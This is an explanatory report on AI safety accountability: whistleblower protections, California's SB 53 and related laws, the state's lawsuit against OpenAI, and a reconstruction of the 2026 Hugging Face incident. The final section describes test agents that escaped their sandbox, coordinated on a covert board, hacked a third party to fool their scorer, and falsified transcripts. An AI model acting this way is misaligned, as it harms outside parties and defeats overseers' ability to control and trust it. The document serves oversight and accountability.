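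OpenAI fired three people who had argued for more outside scrutiny, two of whom had just worked on an embarrassing investigation. That is suspicious, but a leak inquiry would naturally look at the employees who talked to outsiders most, so an honest one could have led to the same firings. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have forgiven in someone less critical.

OpenAI's history makes some people less willing to trust it. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claimed that OpenAI was punishing him for taking security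 concerns to the board, and Zvi finds this credible. Still, any company with valuable secrets will sometimes fire people for leaking, and some of them will deny it.

Outsiders therefore can't conclude that the researchers leaked anything, or that OpenAI fired them for their views. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or kept access to email they no longer needed. OpenAI could show records of those cases to an outside lawyer who reports to the board's safety committee, without publishing anyone's personal details.

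Balesni isn't certain about the motive. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him wishes the cause was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Wang said she was worried that employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, because the remaining staff don't know what the three did wrong and can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing the rules on outside contacts that the researchers asked for.

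### What companies promise their employees

A whistleblowing policy should say who receives a report, what the report may cover, and what happens to the person who makes it. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only developer in the institute's index that had published its full policy. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements.

In a letter earlier that year, the Office of Senator Schatz had pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation. The office asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

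OpenAI prohibits retaliation in its Raising Concerns Policy, and in its 2025 Preparedness Framework it tells employees to use that policy if they think the company has broken the framework. This instruction is useful because a breach might otherwise look like a technical disagreement for staff to settle with their manager.

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic also said no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The promise to allow disclosure of the clause matters because OpenAI's old agreements had been secret as well as restrictive.

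xAI's 2025 framework said that employees would have protection if they told government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The word "imminent" makes this promise narrow. An employee who found that the company had skipped a test might not be able to show that anyone was in immediate danger. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but a code that also covers expenses and harassment gives less guidance to someone who thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold.

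None of these promises shows that a channel works. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing gave employees no way to share information confidentially. A company could give better evidence by publishing how many safety reports it received each year, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who made them still work there. Receiving no reports in a year would be a bad sign at a company with thousands of employees.

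### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers and bars developers from using contracts to stop those employees from making protected reports. The table compares SB 53 with the EU's rules and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

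| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a specific danger |
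| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

SB 53 partly solves the problem of reporting dangers that break no law. An employee can report a catastrophic risk without showing that it is illegal. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so their employees can report a breach of the framework as a breach of the law.

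These developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. This gives directors a source of information about safety that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which Helen Toner said OpenAI's old board lacked.

The law also makes it easier to prove retaliation. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report. This could decide an ambiguous case like the October firings.

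SB 53's biggest weakness is that it protects so few employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who maintains servers might discover that a model has bypassed its monitors, but may not be covered if managing safety risks isn't part of the job. Other California law protects employees who report illegal acts, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

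SB 53 also doesn't list outside safety groups among the people an employee can tell, so Korbak's conversations with METR and Balesni's with Greenblatt were probably not protected reports. The concerns Korbak and Balesni raised inside OpenAI might be protected if they had reasonable cause to think those concerns revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. In limited cases it also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or when the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of the most capable models, has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. However, a researcher who loses a job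 in San Francisco may not be able to rely on the directive.

The federal bill would protect employees across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. Like SB 53, it would cover reports to the authorities and within the company, so an employee who confided in an outside evaluator would still be taking a risk.

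Broader bills also contain protections for whistleblowers. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a June 2026 draft that would include them in a national standard and suspend state rules on AI development for three years. The American Leadership in AI Act, a package introduced in April, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any of these bills not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

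## What the law makes companies disclose and what it punishes

Most of the rules in California's SB 53 govern what companies must publish and what they may not say, though it also protects some employees who report dangers. Ordinary consumer law forbids many false safety claims too, and California used it to sue OpenAI in November 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates') exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of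 using models internally.

SB 53 lets each company decide in its own framework how dangerous a model may be and which tests it has to pass, then requires the company to follow that framework. A company with a strict framework can therefore break the law by doing something that a company with a loose one is free to do. This gives lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may" in the framework, or to leave specific promises out of it. OpenAI put many of its 2026 training rules in posts instead of its framework, although nothing public suggests that SB 53 was the reason.

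OpenAI and Anthropic each have two framework documents. A company that breaks a promise found only in the document it doesn't treat as its SB 53 framework may not have broken this part of the law.

Companies can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A reader who notices that a company has dropped a duty can look for its reasons, and a missing justification may itself be a violation.

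A large developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. xAI published its system card for Grok 4 weeks after deploying the model. A large developer that did the same now would be breaking the law if SB 53 covered the model.

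The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could therefore argue that an "experimental" version, like its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was mainly for evaluation, though this would be hard to believe if millions of people were using it for their work.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the duty to follow the framework, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them, including in interviews and blog posts.

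A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who hasn't asked the review group may sincerely say that every model passed review but have no reasonable basis for saying so.

SB 53 doesn't limit its ban on false statements to public ones. If a chief executive gave directors a false account of a framework review today, the state could argue that the company had broken the law. The company would probably reply that a conversation with its own board isn't a statement by the company. No court seems to have decided this. The law doesn't apply to what Sam Altman told OpenAI's board about GPT-4, because it took effect later.

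One objection, posted on the forum page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a drawback, because a frank interview can be more informative than a framework. But large developers still have to publish their frameworks and model reports, and a careful company can say that it is unsure.

### Why many incidents stay private

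Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI agent that escaped from a test, spent two days inside another company's servers and did $5 million of damage without hurting anyone would fall far below that level. The developer would probably have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the duty would not apply if the deception happened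 in a test designed to provoke it.

California legislators narrowed the law through amendments. According to a state Assembly analysis, these limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, added a good-faith defence, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, but they cannot use public records requests to see what companies have reported. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of these reports. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The summaries could show that incidents are becoming more common, but not which company had them.

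Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to check whether the company removed information for a permitted reason or just to avoid embarrassment.

The public may learn little about enforcement. After the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A lack of news therefore doesn't mean that the state examined the complaint and rejected it.

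### The other laws

The table compares SB 53 with the main laws in New York and the EU, and with two California laws on auditors.

| Law | Who is covered | What the public sees | What regulators see | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks, model reports, yearly anonymised summaries | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026; first state summaries due from January 2027 |
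| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | A register of auditors | Auditors' registration details; auditors keep their reports for ten years | None for a developer that has no audit | SB 813 in January 2027; registration by January 2029, with some deadlines since moved forward |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
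| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Companies will have to report before they fully understand what went wrong, so early reports will contain mistakes. Those mistakes are acceptable because early reports give the state a chance to act while the danger continues.

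A dishonest company could be fined far more under the EU's law. The European Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

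The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce risk. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the Act, and refusing to sign doesn't mean that a company is breaking it. A drawback of the EU system is that the regulator may know about a serious problem at a company long before the public does.

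### Who may audit, and who must

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. How much these audits help the public will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much of the findings outsiders can read.

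In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both cover assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing these audits after that date. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-recognised "independent verification organizations" and takes effect on 1 January, according to a California Senate press release.

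California's rules on auditor independence are fairly strict. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of that audit. If Accenture's work at Anthropic counted as a covered audit, its existing business with Anthropic would raise a difficult question under these rules.

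An audit can also help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. This gives developers a reason to get one voluntarily, but some may want the cheapest audit that will protect them in court. The required report must set out the audit's scope, results and any remedies, which should make a superficial audit easier to spot for those who can read the report.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq says the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier developers, which would give the state its own version of the embedded assessors that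 companies now choose.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

A false safety claim can be illegal even if no AI law covers it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to lie. State laws work similarly.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of claiming to protect calls with end-to-end encryption when it kept keys that could unlock them. Zoom settled and agreed to regular outside assessments of its security. Zoom's users could not have discovered the problem by making a call, just as ChatGPT's users cannot tell from its answers whether OpenAI monitored the model's training.

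A company might claim that "all our frontier models undergo rigorous safety testing before release." "Rigorous" would be hard to prove false, and a court might dismiss it as the usual praise sellers give their products. But "all" and "before release" are factual, so if the company had released a model without testing it, a regulator could use the sentence as evidence of deception. The company might answer that customers did not care about the testing, which would be easier to argue for a free chatbot than for a model sold to hospitals.

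Voluntary pledges are harder to enforce this way. A company deceives people if it makes a promise it never intended to keep, or says it is keeping a promise it has already broken. If it honestly changes its mind and says so, it has broken the promise but probably not deceived anyone. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so a deception case would be weak, though it would be strong if the company had kept advertising the pledge after removing it. Nobody can sue a company under the White House Accord, but a company that falsely told customers it complied could face a claim under consumer law.

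A state can also make a company's pledge legally binding. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. If OpenAI skipped such a review, the state might be able to enforce the agreement without showing that any customer had been misled.

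An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety and began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC has announced no findings, and the public doesn't know which statements the agency is examining. A company under investigation may have done nothing wrong, especially when the inquiry covers much of the industry.

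### What a prospectus could add

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the main risks. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, usually without proving that the company knew it was false. Executives who make broad safety claims in interviews would have to be much more careful in this document.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been moving towards a share sale, but neither seems to have published a prospectus that describes its safety processes. Companies can first submit a draft confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they must make it public at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors.

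When these documents appear, the risk sections will probably attract the most attention, but many of their warnings will be too general to check. For example, "our safeguards may fail" is true of every company. A sentence such as "our safety committee reviews every model before release" would be much more useful, because investors could sue if it were false.

A warning can also mislead if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors continue part of a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had reported no material change in its risks after Google discovered a privacy flaw in its social network. An AI company might face a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape their test environments without mentioning that they already had.

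### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first state lawsuit specifically over cyberattacks by the company's models. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June, and several other states have sued over it too.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it develops its models. According to the complaint, the company promised "robust monitoring" and secure test environments that would keep its models from doing damage outside, and assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own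 internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

These are the complaint's summaries of OpenAI's statements, and the case will depend partly on the original wording. If OpenAI had claimed constant oversight of all its experiments, the monitoring gaps it admitted in August would make that claim false. If it had claimed only that it monitored models its staff were using, the claim could have been true but easy to misread. A court would also want the date of each statement, since OpenAI's monitoring changed over the summer.

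California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

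The nuisance claim covers a gap in deception law. An AI agent under test could attack the network of a hospital that had never read OpenAI's safety statements. The hospital would not have been misled, but the testing would still have put it in danger. But public nuisance law developed for problems such as pollution and blocked roads, and OpenAI can argue that a few escapes from a test environment are too different from these to count.

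The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, but neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other laws.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct, and to fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. But a court could instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and has also sued Altman personally, according to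 PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### The 80 incidents and the alleged obstruction

The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

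Some retellings have already changed what the number means. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint then referred to "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid. To know how worried to be, the public would need a list with the date of each incident, what the agent did, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

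OpenAI's disclosure policy makes the gap harder to explain. Mint reports that on 16 September the company promised to favour transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". It might have good reasons for not disclosing all 80, such as unfinished investigations or a different way of counting, or it might have kept its promise by reporting several events together. OpenAI could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing the list with dangerous details removed.

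Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, for which his office issued a subpoena in September. He says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

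A company can lawfully object to a subpoena that it thinks is too broad, and a court can decide how much the company must hand over. OpenAI may also have planned to provide more documents later. The letters between the two sides would show what the state asked for, what OpenAI offered, and whether OpenAI missed any deadlines.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and its framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

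Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar failures, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. This could help OpenAI argue that it was as careful as its competitors, but it doesn't answer the deception claim, because other companies' failures don't make a false statement true. In the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press, he does not dispute the number of incidents or explain what OpenAI gave the state. He may have been leaving that for court.

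Bonta's motives for suing OpenAI matter less than the records he can produce. He may not be singling the company out, since TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that in September he said his office was also examining Anthropic. California has a financial reason to be lenient with both companies, which were linked to about half of the $366 billion in industry-related venture capital the state attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. But attorneys general are elected politicians, and suing an unpopular company can help their careers.

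No court has ruled on any of the allegations. California presents its facts "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand. In Florida's suit, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. Readers can check quoted public statements immediately, but checking claims about OpenAI's internal culture will require documents or testimony.

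### Finding and using the records

Most of the useful documents are free, and reading the original often takes less time than comparing several news reports about it.

| Record | Where to find it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The developer's website | Which document the company names as its framework, and the reasons for any change |
| Report on a new model | The developer's website, often inside the system card | The date, the results and the part outside evaluators played |
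| California's incident summaries | The Office of Emergency Services or the state legislature, from 2027 | The number and types of incident |
| California's complaint | The attorney general's website | Quoted statements, dates and sources |
| OpenAI's response and later rulings | San Francisco Superior Court's records | Which facts OpenAI denies, and which documents it has to produce |
| Prospectus | The SEC's public database | Specific claims about safety reviews, and past incidents |
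| The laws themselves | Official legislative websites | Definitions, exceptions and start dates |

Unofficial copies are convenient for finding a passage. GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), for example, has the version that became law and the date the governor approved it. But earlier versions of a bill stay online, so it is worth comparing a clause with the official text before quoting it in public. Someone who read only the earlier SB 53 analysis would wrongly believe that California requires yearly audits from 2030.

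The next document to look for is OpenAI's formal response to California's lawsuit. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, although they often get more time. OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss some of the claims, arguing that they fail even if the alleged facts are true. A dismissal on that basis would not establish whether OpenAI's safety statements were accurate, and a settlement might not either, since companies often settle without admitting anything.

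If the case continues, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The most valuable evidence would be the incident list, the monitoring records from before July, and any internal warnings that the safeguards were too weak. Some of this will probably remain sealed. Bonta's office has publicly asked for relevant information, and anyone who has some can send it there. It would be safer for employees to check first whether the law protects them.

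## Comparing stated safeguards with an incident: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups all published accounts of the attack, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI had said about its safeguards with what happened, in much more detail than a system card allows.

### What OpenAI had said before July

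The comparison should start with what the company said before the attack. After a promise fails, the company may play down what it promised, and critics may remember a stronger promise than the one it made.

OpenAI made its most detailed claim about monitoring in March 2026. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company had spent five months monitoring the AI agents its staff used for coding, across tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many during deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and these went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. OpenAI also said the monitor had caught every interaction that employees reported separately.

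This claim covered coding by staff, not tests of dangerous abilities, in which OpenAI switches off some safeguards to see what a model can do.

In its system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI rated the model Sol as High for cyber abilities but below Critical, and said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. The company also had an incident response plan. The California Attorney General claims in his lawsuit that OpenAI had described its test environments as secure enough to stop models from breaking out.

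### From the first warnings to the final reports

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the software around them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on an internal service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices the board and some of the access |
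| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test; on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
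| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the events since May at Black Hat, a security conference |
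| 18 August | OpenAI announces new rules on monitoring and isolation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after making the connection. But its first post could give readers too good an impression of its monitoring. In it, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, but only six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

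Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But by OpenAI's account in the Black Hat talk, which Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, its own alert came first, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that these had already been revoked. So OpenAI seems to have noticed the misbehaviour itself but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what it had led to.

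The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had not yet introduced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

### What each account added

| Account | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | The first public notice; which kinds of data and credentials the attacker reached; a report to law enforcement | Who was responsible, and which model |
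| Hugging Face, late July | A reconstruction of about 17,600 actions | What the agents were thinking |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The warnings since May; damage to OpenAI's own systems; contact with other companies' services; planned changes | Which rules applied to the staff who let the tests continue |
| METR and Redwood, 26 August | How the agents cooperated and why they joined in | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

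Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets. At that point, it could see what the attacker did but not why. It later reconstructed the attack and concluded that the AI agents behind it were trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the test of hacking skills they were taking (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

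Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* because they could read the agents' chains of thought. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would reject a correct answer if they had found it the wrong way.

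They were mistaken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer. The attack therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them discovered the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI quotes a few that refused, but the models' own judgement was clearly not a reliable safeguard.

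Some early statements needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary, so the correction isn't evidence of bad faith, but anyone quoting the post needs to give the date of the version they read.

### Six days inside OpenAI

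Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back to examine more data, and each time they revised their report substantially. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, the public would have received a much less accurate account.

They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its model for the analysis, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000.

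OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test whether important agents were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, because if a company had left out the worst transcripts, many messages would have had no matching transcript.

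Other limits were harder to overcome. The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Most transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity, and the agents had falsified entries in some transcripts.

The investigators had so much material that they also had to rely on AI. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

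People can recheck the count of agents on the board with ordinary searches of the data. Claims about what the agents wanted depend more on the AI summaries, so they deserve less confidence.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal starting date of 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and none covered the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response. So the investigators could not tell the public whether staff had followed the company's rules when they let the test continue on 27 June.

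OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. One redaction they noted covered how the main model was trained and used, which could matter because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has stricter rules for models in large-scale internal deployment than for research-only models.

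A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has since called for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study their training data, neither of which was possible here.

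The two August reports both rely on OpenAI's data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Hugging Face's logs are especially valuable because they are the main evidence that OpenAI did not collect itself, but they can't show what happened inside OpenAI before the attack.

### The earlier statements and the record

| Earlier statement | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored coding agents used by its staff | OpenAI says monitoring covered a "significant majority" of this use | Borne out for most use, on OpenAI's word |
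| The monitor caught everything employees had reported | No outsider has published a check | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level | Another model led the attack; Sol agents reproduced part of it | Unknown |
| Safeguards sufficiently reduced GPT-5.6's risks | OpenAI had switched some of them off for the tests | Unknown |
| OpenAI had an incident response plan | The plan existed, but OpenAI has since added rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run | Borne out |
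| Test environments would keep models from breaking out, in California's summary | Agents reached the internet in May and again in July | Contradicted |
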